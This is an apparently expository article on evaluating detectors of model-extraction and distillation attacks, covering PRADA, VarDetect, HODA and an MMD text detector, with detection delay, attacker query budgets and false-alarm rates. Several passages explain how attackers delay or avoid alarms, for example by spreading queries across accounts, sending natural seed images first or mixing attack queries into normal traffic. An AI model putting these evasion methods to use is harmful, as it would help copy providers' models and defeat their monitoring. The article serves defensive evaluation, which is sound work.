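# Evaluating model-extraction detectors: detection delay, attacker budget and false alarms

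## Model extraction and the detectors that watch for it

In model extraction, an attacker who can only send inputs to a machine-learning model and read its outputs trains a copy of it. The attacker sends many inputs, records the outputs and trains a second model on the pairs. Companies that sell access to models want to detect this, and since about 2018 researchers have proposed detectors that examine incoming queries and raise an alarm when a customer's traffic looks like an extraction attempt. The attacker keeps any answers received before the alarm, so much of the alarm's value depends on how early it comes.

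Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, ran several such attacks query by query. One target was a hosted classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with an accuracy of about 98%. The attacker first sends 100 ordinary images, ten of each digit, and trains a copy on the answers. That copy already agrees with the original on about 83% of test digits. From query 101 on, the attacker sends synthetic images made by altering earlier ones, and the PRADA detector raises its alarm at query 130 or 140, depending on the sensitivity the defender has chosen. If nobody stops the attack, agreement reaches about 98% after 102,400 queries.

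Whether that alarm came in time depends on what the attacker needs the copy for. If 80% agreement is enough, the alarm was too late, because the attacker had reached that level by query 100, at least 30 queries earlier. An attacker who needed 95% agreement still had most of the queries to make. The alarm was also early for attackers who want to craft adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misreads them. These attackers craft the examples on the copy and hope they will also fool the original. Of the examples aimed at a particular wrong digit, 6.5% worked on the original at query 100 and 39.3% at query 102,400.

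### Victim, surrogate and interface

The hosted model is called the victim and the copy is called the surrogate. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, call them the "target" and the "substitute", and papers on language models often call the copy a "student". The attacker accesses the victim through a query interface, usually a paid API (application programming interface), which accepts an input, returns an output and hides the victim's architecture and weights. For a classifier, the output may be only a label or a probability for every class.

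Most extractions of neural networks follow the process that Juuti and colleagues described. The attacker gathers some seed inputs, sends them to the target model and trains a first surrogate on the answers. The attacker then uses the surrogate to choose further inputs, typically by altering images so that they move towards the boundary between two classes. The attacker sends the altered images, retrains the surrogate, and repeats these steps until the copy is good enough or the budget runs out. In one early variant, the number of labelled images doubles with each round, so ten rounds turn 100 images into 102,400.

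Extraction takes many queries because each answer reveals little. A label that names one of ten digits carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, while the digit classifier in the example has 486,011 parameters. The attacker only has to imitate the classifier's behaviour, not recover its parameters, but that still requires locating its decision boundaries across the whole range of inputs that matter. For very simple models, such as logistic regression, an attacker can treat the outputs as a system of equations and solve it with a few queries. Juuti and colleagues found the methods from that line of work ineffective on deep networks.

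The surrogate's quality depends on how the attacker trains it as well as on the queries. Juuti and colleagues also ran an older attack that starts from 100 seed images of the same kind but trains its surrogate with fixed settings, whereas the newer attack searches for good ones. After those 100 images, the older attack's surrogate reached 40% agreement, more than 40 points below the newer attack's. The difference arises during training on the attacker's own computer, where no detector can observe it.

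For language models, the same activity is called distillation, a term that also covers an ordinary technique laboratories use to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reserves "distillation attack" for covert, large-scale campaigns that reproduce one developer's model capabilities in another model without permission. These campaigns are far larger than the digit example. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together drew over 16 million exchanges from Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A joint advisory from NSA, CISA and the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), reports that billions of tokens have been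 taken from American developers over millions of requests since late 2024.

It is harder to tell whether detection came in time in MiniMax's campaign, which ran to over 13 million exchanges. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but a model can be useful to its makers well before they release it. Anthropic's account also gives only the total number of exchanges, not the number at the moment of detection.

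### Why detectors keep a history

A single query rarely reveals an attacker. The first 100 images in the digit attack are ordinary digits. Text queries reveal even less. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) point out in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* that attackers take their queries from natural text, standard task inputs and subject-matter questions, all of which honest users also send. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and to reason transparently. The prompt becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

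Liu and colleagues also tested methods that score texts one at a time. They measured how often each method ranked a random extraction query as more unusual than a random benign one, so guessing would score 50%. DATE, a neural anomaly detector for text, scored 49.5%. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a text lies from the centre of the benign ones, scored 70.1%, which is better than chance but a poor basis for accusing a customer.

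There are also practical objections to raising an alarm for every odd query. In *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) argue that the alarms would overwhelm the provider's security team, and that honest users also send an occasional odd input, which is harmless on its own.

Detectors therefore keep a record of past queries and analyze them together, which is called stateful detection. The queries analyzed together form a stream, and in most of the literature one stream is one account. Storage is manageable even when the queries are images. Juuti and colleagues estimate between 1 and 30 megabytes for a client who has sent 6,000 of them. Grouping queries by account is the weak point because, as Khilar (2026) observes in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, a capable attacker can spread a campaign over many accounts,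 each of which then looks like an ordinary user.

### How three detectors decide

PRADA tests whether the distances between an account's queries follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Distances between points picked at random from a bounded space nearly do, and Juuti and colleagues expect much the same of an honest customer's images. An attacker who makes each new image by shifting an old one a fixed step produces the same distance repeatedly, which puts a spike in the curve. For each new query, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest image that the victim assigned to the same class, searching a thinned-out record of the account's earlier queries. It pools the distances from all classes, discards those more than three standard deviations from the mean, and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W, a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the data depart from normality. PRADA raises an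 alarm when W drops below a threshold, which is the only setting the defender chooses. The test does not run until the account has more than 100 distances on record, and the first image in each class does not produce a distance. With ten digit classes, the earliest possible alarm is therefore at query 111, after the attacker has already submitted all 100 seed images.

VarDetect, developed by Pal and colleagues, compares an account's recent queries with the victim model's training data. It passes each image through a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers, in this case 32. Pal and colleagues train the autoencoder to place the victim's training images in one region of the compressed space and noisy versions of those images in another, so they need no examples of real attacks. VarDetect keeps each account's last 100 queries and measures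 how far their distribution is from that of the training images. It first checks an account after 100 queries and raises an alarm whenever the distance exceeds a threshold, so it treats users as honest only if their inputs resemble the training data.

The gap that VarDetect measures is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It turns every item in two samples into a vector of features, averages the vectors within each sample, and takes the distance between the two averages:

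$$\mathrm{MMD}(A,B)=\left\lVert \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\varphi(a)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\varphi(b)\right\rVert$$

Here A and B are the samples, and φ maps items to features. If φ left the items unchanged, MMD would compare only the two sample means and miss any difference in spread or shape. In practice, φ is replaced by a kernel, a function that scores how similar two items are. The usual Gaussian kernel corresponds to a set of features so rich that, for large samples, MMD goes to zero only when the two distributions are the same. The squared MMD equals the average similarity within A, plus the average similarity within B, minus twice the average similarity between A and B.

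Liu and colleagues apply the same measure to text, comparing new queries with the service's own past benign traffic. A sentence encoder turns each query into a vector. The detector collects a window of 1,500 queries, from one account or several, and averages the squared MMD between that window and each of 20 random batches of 1,500 past benign queries. Liu and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of 1,000 comparisons between pairs of benign batches, and the detector raises an alarm when a window scores above it. The method needs no attack data, but it does need past traffic that the provider can trust to be benign, and it produces no result until the window is full.

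### What an evaluation has to report

An evaluation of any of these detectors has to report three quantities together. Detection delay is the number of queries the attacker has sent when the detector raises its first alarm. The attacker budget is the number of queries the attacker needs to reach a stated surrogate quality, such as 80% agreement. An alarm is in time if the delay is smaller than the budget. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest customers' streams, windows or accounts that the detector flags.

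Detection delay and false-alarm rate need to be reported together, because a detector can eliminate delay by flagging every query, including those from honest customers, or eliminate false alarms by never flagging anything, which lets every attack run to completion. VarDetect can behave in either way, depending on its threshold. Pal and colleagues tested it on a clothing-image classifier with query streams from three kinds of attacker and two kinds of benign user. A threshold of 0 flagged all five streams, and a threshold of 2.5 flagged none. Thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 flagged all three attackers and neither benign user. On a traffic-sign classifier, only one of the six thresholds they tried (0.5) flagged every attacker and no benign users.

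The attacker budget can also make a detector look better than it is, depending on which attack is used. Juuti and colleagues ran one attack against the digit classifier that starts from random pixels, and PRADA took 5,560 queries to detect it. They do not count this as a concern because the attack is so slow that, after 102,400 queries, its surrogate agreed with the victim on about 6% of test digits. Almost any delay looks short compared with a budget that large, but a delay of 130 queries is too long against the attack that exceeds 80% agreement within 100.

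Figures about real campaigns are also hard to interpret without an attacker budget. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that, on early evidence, new methods had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. A 99 percent cut to the 16 million exchanges in the earlier campaigns would leave 160,000, about the size of DeepSeek's entire part in them. The percentage alone doesn't show whether 160,000 exchanges are enough for a useful surrogate, because that depends on the capability the attacker wants.

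## Detection delay: how many queries pass before the alarm

Suppose a detector checks an account after every query, and let $a_t$ be 1 if the alarm is on after query $t$ and 0 if it is off. The detection delay is then:

$$D=\min\{t\geq 1 : a_t=1\}$$

If the attacker sends T queries without triggering an alarm, the experiment shows only that D is larger than T. The definition leaves several choices open, and papers usually don't discuss them, so two published delays may not measure the same thing.

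### What to count, and from where

In most experiments, the first query from the attacker's new account is also the first attack query. Outside the laboratory, the attack can begin much later. If a customer sends 1,000 ordinary queries, begins an extraction and sets off the alarm 130 queries later, the delay is 1,130 queries counted from the account's first query and 130 counted from the first attack query. The smaller number better reflects what the attacker has gained, but only an experimenter can compute it, because a provider doesn't know when the attack began. The counts also differ when an attacker mixes attack queries with ordinary ones. If one query in every ten is an attack query, the attacker has sent only 100 of them when an alarm comes at query 1,000.

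An account's history can also change when the alarm comes. VarDetect looks only at an account's last 100 queries, and Pal and colleagues tested it on streams that mixed attack queries with ordinary clothing images. At a threshold of 0.25, it caught the streams with 15% attack queries and missed those with 5%. An established customer who turned to extraction would therefore probably set off the alarm within about 15 attack queries, whereas VarDetect doesn't check a new account, however blatant the attack, until it has made 100 queries. PRADA should be slower to flag an established account than a new one, because a long honest record would dilute the spike that an attack produces in its pooled distances.

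Some detectors judge queries in separate blocks and can raise an alarm only at the end of a block. If each block contains W queries and the kth block is the first to be flagged, the delay is kW queries. Papers on such detectors tend to report W and the share of attack blocks flagged, but not k. If every attack block had the same chance p of being flagged, independently of the others, k would average 1/p and the delay would average W/p. A detector that flags half of all 50-query attack blocks would then take 100 queries on average to raise an alarm, while one that flags 90% of 500-query attack blocks would take about 556, despite its higher detection rate.

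### Attacks that never set off the alarm

Calculating an average detection delay requires a rule for missed attacks. In an invented example, ten attackers each send 10,000 queries. Detector A catches five of them at query 200 and the other five at query 2,000, so its mean delay is 1,100. Detector B catches the same five at query 200 and misses the rest. B's mean delay over the attacks it caught is 200, which makes it look more than five times as fast as A, although A does at least as well against every attacker.

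Counting each of the five missed attacks at its full 10,000 queries gives B a mean delay of 5,100 queries. But this mean depends on the attack length the experimenter picked, and doubling that length would raise the mean to 10,100 with the same detector. A safer measure is the share of all attacks caught by query 100, by query 500 and so on, because the missed attacks stay in the denominator.

### The earliest possible alarm

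A detector that must collect a sample of queries before it can run its test has a minimum delay, whatever its threshold. PRADA's minimum is 111 queries for ten digit classes, and it rises by one for each additional class that the attacker's early images cover. On a traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes, it can reach 144.

The minimum delay is much longer for the text detector of Liu and colleagues. Its window is 1,500 queries, so a single account can collect 1,500 answers before the first verdict. If the window pools several accounts, each contributes only some of those queries. The delay can also exceed one window. If a provider uses non-overlapping windows, an attack that begins halfway through one shares it with 750 ordinary queries, and if that mixed window passes, the next verdict comes only after 2,250 attack queries. A shorter window would allow an earlier alarm but leave less evidence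 for each verdict, so the detector would miss more attacks or raise more false alarms.

### PRADA's delays, query by query

To measure delay, Juuti and colleagues took the queries that each attack had generated against the digit and traffic-sign classifiers, sent them one at a time in their original order, and counted how many had passed when PRADA raised its alarm.

Three of the four attacks start with ten natural images per class (100 for the digits and 430 for the signs) and then alter them. The Papernot attack pushes each image away from its current class. T-RND pushes each image towards a randomly chosen class, with a larger step. Color shifts the colour channels at random. The Tramèr attack instead sends 5,000 images of random pixels, then searches along the lines between them for places where the victim model's output changes. The table gives the number of queries each attack had sent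 at the first alarm.

| Attack | Digits, threshold 0.96 | Signs, threshold 0.87 | Signs, threshold 0.90 | Signs, threshold 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot | 120 | 430 | 430 | 430 |
| T-RND | 130 | missed | missed | 440 |
| Color | not run | 550 | 480 | 440 |
| Tramèr | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 | 5,020 |

These numbers depend largely on when each attack changes method. On the digits, the alarm came 20 queries after the Papernot attack began altering images and 30 queries after T-RND did. On the signs, most alarms came within 20 queries of the change, as Juuti and colleagues point out. The exceptions are Color at the two lower thresholds, which took 120 and 50 queries, and the Tramèr attack on the digits, which took 560. The attack's design therefore determines the first 100, 430 or 5,000 queries in each cell, and only the remainder measures how quickly PRADA reacts.

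The Papernot figure for the signs equals the number of seed images, probably because it was rounded. Read literally, it would mean that the alarm came before the first altered image. But every figure in the table is a multiple of ten, and T-RND also starts with 430 natural images, which did not set off an alarm at the two lower thresholds. Juuti and colleagues report one number per attack and threshold, with no spread across repeated runs.

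An attacker can easily send more natural images before the first altered one or, with enough natural images, send no altered ones at all. In a separate experiment, Juuti and colleagues trained surrogates on up to 50 natural images per class and no altered ones, but they did not report running PRADA on those queries. If an attacker opened with 500 natural digits and the alarm again came 20 to 30 queries after the first altered image, the delay would be about 525 queries, roughly four times the published figure, with the same detector and threshold.

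The traffic-sign results also show how much a missed attack can change the mean delay. PRADA missed T-RND at the two lower thresholds because the attack's large step happens to produce distances spread much like those between natural traffic signs. At a threshold of 0.87, the mean delay over the three attacks that PRADA caught is 2,000 queries. Counting T-RND as a delay of about 110,880 queries, the full length of the attack, raises the mean to about 29,000. At 0.94, PRADA caught all four attacks with a mean delay of about 1,580 queries, but it also raised many false alarms on series of photographs taken while approaching the same sign.

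### What later papers report

Attacks that use only natural images never change method, so PRADA has no change to detect. In the best-known of them, Knockoff Nets, the attacker sends unaltered pictures from a public collection that resembles the victim's subject matter. Several later detectors are designed to catch this attack as well, but their evaluations mostly fix the number of queries in advance and measure how many attacks the detector flags within that number.

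*HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2021) did this for its own detector and two older ones. HODA uses 5 or 11 snapshots of the victim saved at different points in its training. For each query, it finds the earliest snapshot from which the predicted label no longer changes. Labels tend to settle later for attack images than for images like the training data. After an account has sent a set number of queries, HODA compares the distribution of these settling points with that of normal images and decides once whether to flag the account. The table shows the share of attack streams each detector flagged when the victim was a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each column covers two attacks.

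| Detector | Queries judged | Attacks with altered images | Attacks with natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| PRADA | 500 | 94–97% | 2–4% |
| VarDetect | 100 | 100% | 1–17% |
| VarDetect | 500 | 100% | 74–100% |
| HODA, 5 snapshots | 100 | 100% | 94% |
| HODA, 11 snapshots | 50 | 100% | over 99% |
| HODA, 11 snapshots | 100 | 100% | 100% |

Results at several stream lengths approximate the share of attacks caught by a given query, and they are more informative than a mean delay. For example, they show that VarDetect can catch Knockoff Nets but needs far more than its standard 100 queries. They also show that delay depends on the victim model. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, PRADA flagged no streams of either kind at 500 queries, but at 1,000 it flagged 67% to 74% of the streams with altered images.

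Sadeghzadeh and colleagues gave each of 10,000 simulated attackers a random selection from the 50,000 queries of a complete attack, not the first 50 or 100, so these figures are not true delays. This should matter little for Knockoff Nets if the attacker sends the pictures in random order. But attacks that alter images start with natural seed images, which are a small part of the 50,000, so a random selection contains few of them. A real attacker's first 50 queries could all be seed images that look like honest traffic, so a detection rate of 100% at 50 queries does not mean that the alarm would come at query 50.

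Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) claim in *FDINET* that their detector can raise an alarm with just 50 queries, but 50 is the size of the blocks in which it judges queries. FDINet measures how far a query's features inside the victim network lie from those of typical training images, and a small classifier labels each query as suspicious or not. The detector flags a block if the share of suspicious queries is above a threshold. In tests of six attacks against four image classifiers, FDINet flagged between 80% and 100% of the 50-query blocks, depending on the attack and the victim.

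Such percentages don't show which blocks the detector missed. With blocks of 500 queries, FDINet flagged 88% of the blocks from the Papernot attack on a traffic-sign classifier. Yao and colleagues generated 50,000 queries, or 100 blocks, for each attack, so FDINet missed 12 blocks. The alarm came at query 500 if FDINet flagged the first block, but at query 6,500 if the 12 missed blocks came first. Some early misses are plausible because the attack starts from a small batch of the victim's own training images.

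FDINet also tests whether two accounts are working together by checking whether their queries have similar feature distances. This takes far more than 50 queries; Yao and colleagues used 50,000 from each account in their test.

For comparison, Yao and colleagues tested PRADA and SEAT and concluded that both fail at 50 queries. PRADA could not have raised an alarm, because it needs more than 100 distances and 50 queries cannot produce that many. SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner designed in 2021, is meant to catch attackers who send many similar images. Its low detection rate is partly an effect of the block size. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 9.3% of the 50-query blocks from the Papernot attack and 91% of the 500-query blocks. If blocks were independent, the average delay would be nearly the same for both sizes, about 538 queries with the short blocks and 549 with the long ones. On the traffic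 signs, SEAT did fail at 50 queries, flagging 4.2% of the attack blocks and 4.4% of the benign ones.

*Protecting Object Detection Models From Model Extraction Attack via Feature Space Coverage* (Li, Pu and colleagues, IJCAI 2024) counts the queries made before detection. It tests two attacks, CloudLeak and MEAOD, on object detectors, which are models that locate and name the objects in a picture. The defence, OSD, tracks how quickly an account's queries cover the range of features the model recognises, on the reasoning that an attacker needs examples of as many kinds of object as possible. An account that covers them too quickly enters a confirmation stage. The service then shifts the boxes it returns around large objects and checks whether the account's later pictures contain fewer such objects, as they might if the shifted boxes had degraded the attacker's copy of the model.

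Confirmation adds to the delay. If an account first looks suspicious after N queries, confirmation takes another ηN, where η is a setting the defender chooses, so the final verdict comes after (1 + η)N queries. Li and colleagues show their query counts only in a chart and do not explain whether the counts include the confirmation stage or how they handled missed attacks in them. Their accuracy and false-alarm figures imply that three of eight attack streams escaped detection when the victim was a Fast-RCNN model trained on everyday photographs.

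*D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes the wait for a full window. Its detector looks at an account's latest 16 or 32 queries. Before a new account sends anything, the service fills the window with images from the victim's training data. The detector can therefore score the first query, but the window then also holds at least 15 harmless training images. The window consists entirely of the account's own queries only after the account has sent 16 or 32. Some attacks look normal even then. In the hardest test that drew benign queries from the victim's own test set, with windows of 32, a threshold that accepted 95% of benign queries also accepted 4.8% of attack queries.

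D-ADD has no alarm that ends an attack. When the score is too high, the service returns a random label, but it scores the next query afresh, so an account receives true answers again once its recent queries look normal. Mei and colleagues ran Knockoff Nets and two attacks that generate their own images, and they report the surrogates' final accuracy but no query count. The nearest equivalent to a detection delay would be the number of true answers an attacker collects before the first random label, together with the number collected afterwards.

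## Attacker budget: how many queries a useful surrogate takes

To find the attacker budget, an experimenter trains surrogates on more and more of the victim's answers and measures the quality of each one. If $Q(n)$ is the quality after n queries, the budget for a required quality q is:

$$B(q)=\min\{n : Q(n)\geq q\}$$

Experimenters measure Q at only a few values of n, so they can usually only place the budget between two of them. If a surrogate reaches 75% agreement after 1,000 queries and 85% after 5,000, the budget for 80% is between 1,000 and 5,000 queries.

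Many papers report only the total number of queries used. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers. Most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, while attacks that generate their own images often used over a million. These totals are upper limits on the number needed, because a surrogate may stop improving long before the last query. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore separate the number of queries an attack needs from the number an attacker can make, which depends on money, the API's limits and how soon a detector cuts off the account. They also recommend counting the queries used to check the surrogate, which are visible to the provider like the rest.

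### What the surrogate is for

An attacker who wants to run a rival service needs accuracy, the share of test inputs that the surrogate gets right, while one who wants to predict the victim's behaviour, mistakes included, needs agreement with the victim. These goals can require very different numbers of queries, even in one experiment. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right on 93.61% of test images. Their surrogate had the same architecture and learned from up to 45,000 images. It passed 95% accuracy between 20,000 and 45,000 queries, but its agreement with the victim levelled off at 93.50%. The surrogate reproduced about 98% of the victim's correct answers and only 21% of its wrong ones, so the victim's accuracy roughly capped the agreement. Against a victim with 97.14% accuracy, the same kind of surrogate passed 95% agreement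 by 20,000 queries.

Transferability matters to an attacker who wants to fool the victim with adversarial examples, but published figures for it are hard to compare. Larger changes to an image fool a model more easily, and the largest change allowed ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 across 12 papers that measured transferability. This limit can affect the score more than the extraction method does. *Attackers Can Do Better* reports transferability of only 0 to 16% with a technique that makes very small changes, and suggests that larger changes would have raised the figure. A query budget for "50% transferability" is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with the technique and the size of the change.

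Some attackers want only part of what the victim can do. The review of 47 papers describes an experiment by Okada and colleagues in which surrogates that had to copy only some of a classifier's classes scored higher than full copies after the same number of queries. With language models, the part an attacker gets may be the less valuable one. The review also cites Gudibande and colleagues, who trained open models to imitate ChatGPT. The copies picked up its style but remained well behind it in factual accuracy, so a test of style alone would have given a query budget at which the surrogate still got facts wrong.

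### What moves the curve

For the same victim, the number of queries an attacker needs can vary by a factor of more than 40, depending on the attacker's own resources. The victim in *Attackers Can Do Better* was a classifier with 93.61% accuracy that returned only labels, and the table shows how often surrogates agreed with it.

| Attacker's images | Surrogate | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 | Budget for 80% |
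|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, pretrained | 82.5% | 88.5% | 91.0% | 92.4% | 93.4% | at most 1,000 |
| CINIC-10 | ResNet-18, pretrained | 71.5% | 82.2% | 84.7% | 87.5% | 89.6% | 1,000–5,000 |
| Generated | ResNet-18, pretrained | 66.3% | 69.5% | 73.4% | 76.2% | 77.3% | over 45,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SimpleNet, untrained | 51.0% | 73.6% | 81.1% | 86.6% | 91.4% | 5,000–10,000 |

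The victim was trained on CIFAR-10, so the first and last rows describe an attacker with unusually good data. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes but harder images, and Stable Diffusion generated the images in the third row. The query counts exclude another 5,000 images that the attacker used to choose training settings. If the victim had to label those too, the 1,000-query attacks would take 6,000 queries.

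Pretraining matters most when queries are few. The ResNet-18 surrogate was pretrained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, while SimpleNet had no pretraining. With CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-18 led by 31 points after 1,000 queries and by only 2 after 45,000. Pretraining doesn't account for the whole gap, because SimpleNet is also a different and weaker architecture. But pretraining still matters for early alarms, since they are meant to stop attackers at small budgets and attackers can download a good pretrained model for free.

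An attacker can also save queries through active learning, in which the current surrogate ranks the attacker's unlabelled images and the attacker sends only those expected to improve it most. With generated images, 10,000 queries chosen this way gave higher agreement (78.6%) than 45,000 unselected ones. The method was less reliable at 1,000 and 5,000 queries, where it lowered agreement with some victims. Oliynyk and colleagues think a surrogate trained on so few answers cannot yet rank images well.

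Providers can make attackers need more queries by returning labels instead of probabilities, but how much this helps depends on the attacker's data. *Attackers Can Do Better* lists an earlier attack that used unrelated images. It reached 77% agreement after 10,000 queries with probabilities, but with labels it reached only 64% after the same number and needed 30,000 to reach 78%. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) found that probabilities helped when the attacker had few images from the victim's own training set and filled the gap with very different inputs. They made almost no difference when the attacker held images from that set, which is also when an attacker needs the fewest queries.

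Juuti and colleagues' attacks on digit classifiers showed that a better training method can improve the surrogate with the same queries, so any published budget is provisional. One earlier attack with artificial images needed 20 million label-only queries to reach 78.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Oliynyk and colleagues came within a quarter of a percentage point of that accuracy with 45,000. Their attack is called "data-free" because it sends no real images, but its image generator and surrogate had already been trained on large collections of real ones.

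### The zero-query baseline

A surrogate's score after extraction includes whatever it could do before. The attack's contribution is the gain over the starting model, $Q(n)-Q(0)$, where $Q(0)$ is that model's score on the same test before it has seen any of the victim's answers. An untrained ten-class classifier scores about 10%, so nearly everything above that comes from later training. A pretrained language model may already pass most of the test. If it scores 60% both before and after the attack, the attacker has gained no accuracy, however many queries the victim answered.

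Even a real gain may not come from the victim, because the same training with answers from another source might have produced it. Shafran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing language understanding. They gave attackers different shares of the victim's training inputs and trained each surrogate on the victim's probabilities, the victim's labels or the true labels. All three gave nearly the same results, and the surrogates learned at a similar speed. On CIFAR-10, attackers with 10% of the data reached 79% accuracy and those with 50% reached 92%, compared with 95.5% for the victim. An attacker with data of this kind gains little from the victim beyond labels for it.

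Shafran and colleagues estimate that labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images commercially would cost about $2,000 to $2,400. An attack that needs 20 million queries is cheaper than buying the labels only if each query costs less than about $0.00012. Labels for specialised data such as medical images can be expensive or hard to buy, which makes the victim's answers much more valuable.

Agreement also needs a baseline. If the victim is right on a share $v$ of the test inputs and the surrogate on a share $a$, they agree on at least $a+v-1$ of them, because both are right there. In the 45,000-query experiment described earlier, the surrogate's accuracy was 96.67% and the victim's was 93.61%, so they would agree on at least 90.28% of inputs even if the surrogate had never seen the victim's answers. The measured agreement was 93.50%. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying, since true labels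 would not have taught the surrogate the victim's mistakes, although two independent models can also make the same mistake on an ambiguous image.

### From 100 to 10,000 queries to a 70B model

The budget experiment in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lacks the zero-query baseline, which is its main omission. The paper presents a benchmark that follows extraction from the first query to the finished surrogate. Two of its authors also worked on the text detector with the 1,500-query window. The victim is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and every surrogate starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attacker sees only text.

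The budget experiment covers four attacks:

- SeqKD trains the surrogate directly on the victim's answers to prompts from a fixed pool.
- SODA takes the SeqKD surrogate and trains it to prefer the victim's answers to its own.
- Model Leeching puts prompts into templates and trains only on the answer text it extracts from each response.
- QEDKS starts from a few seed questions and generates the rest from templates and follow-up questions.

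Accuracy is the average score on six public tests of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and arithmetic. The benchmark measures fidelity with BERTScore, which compares the wording of the surrogate's and the victim's answers to 3,000 open-ended prompts. Identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. A surrogate that gives the same answer as the victim in different words can therefore score low.

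| Attack | Accuracy, 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 | Similarity, 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70% | 61.10% | 60.54% | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86% | 61.12% | 61.44% | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% | 61.05% | 56.30% | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88% | 59.10% | 57.69% | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |

Increasing the number of queries a hundredfold changed SeqKD's accuracy by less than a point in either direction. With tests of this size, the random selection of questions alone gives each average a standard error of about half a point. Other variation may be larger, because SeqKD with 1,000 unaltered answers scored 58.29% in the benchmark's experiments on rewritten answers, almost three points below the figure in the table, even though those experiments use the same two models.

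Taken at face value, the table shows that three of the four attacks need at most 100 queries to reach 60% accuracy. The number needed could equally be zero, because Liu and colleagues give no score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before extraction. Without that score, we can't tell how much of the 60.70% came from the victim.

The surrogates seem to have learned little from their first 100 queries. SeqKD goes through its data once, in batches of 32, so 100 answers allow only three or four updates to the surrogate. At 100 queries, the four surrogates are also very similar in accuracy and wording, although they learned from different material. The simplest explanation is that all four were still close to their common starting point. That starting point belongs to the same model family as the victim, so the surrogates' wording would somewhat resemble the victim's even without extraction.

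The benchmark reports one score for an untouched starting model, in a test of whether a suspect model descends from the victim. This test used a different pair of models, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the victim and Qwen2.5-7B as the starting model, and counted how often each model chose the victim's answer on 508 multiple-choice questions. Before extraction, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the victim on 27.8% of them. After 1,000 queries, the SeqKD surrogate agreed on 25.2%, the SODA surrogate on 25.4% and the QEDKS surrogate on 46.7%. Only QEDKS brought the surrogate closer to the victim, but it also used ten times SeqKD's learning rate and about four times as many updates. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a published model that took no part in the extraction, agreed with the victim on 70.5%, so an attacker could have matched the victim's answers to these questions more often by downloading that model than by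 training any of the three surrogates.

The fall in similarity at 10,000 queries must come from how the attacks use the answers. An attacker who holds 10,000 answers can train on any 100 of them, so additional answers cannot make the best obtainable surrogate worse. In an average response from SeqKD's surrogate, 46% of the four-word sequences were repeats, up from 12% at 100 queries. Model Leeching's surrogate was less repetitive than before, but it had been trained on extracted answers and lost the victim's phrasing. A budget curve for defenders should show the best surrogate that an attacker can train with up to n queries, since a competent attacker would notice the repetition and change the settings.

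### A thousand reasoning examples

Small numbers of answers can be harmful even if the curve in one benchmark is flat. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces (the steps a model writes before its answer) from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They also report the starting model's scores, so readers can see the gain.

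| Test | Before training | After 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 competition problems in mathematics) | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| MATH500 (500 competition problems) | 84.0% | 92.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (198 doctoral-level science questions) | 49.0% | 56.6% |

Gemini itself scored 60.0% on AIME, so training closed about 70% of the gap between the two models. The gain was seven more correct answers on a test of 30 problems. Adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning made it continue, and raised the score to 56.7% without any more queries.

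To get the 1,000 examples, Muennighoff and colleagues first collected Gemini's traces for 59,029 questions, so a detector at Google's end would have seen some 59,000 queries. They chose the 1,000 partly by the length of the traces, which they could not have known in advance. Simpler ways of choosing 1,000 examples, including random selection, gave AIME scores around 30% lower on average. Training on all 59,029 examples brought no substantial improvement over the selected 1,000, so most of the queries served to find the good examples.

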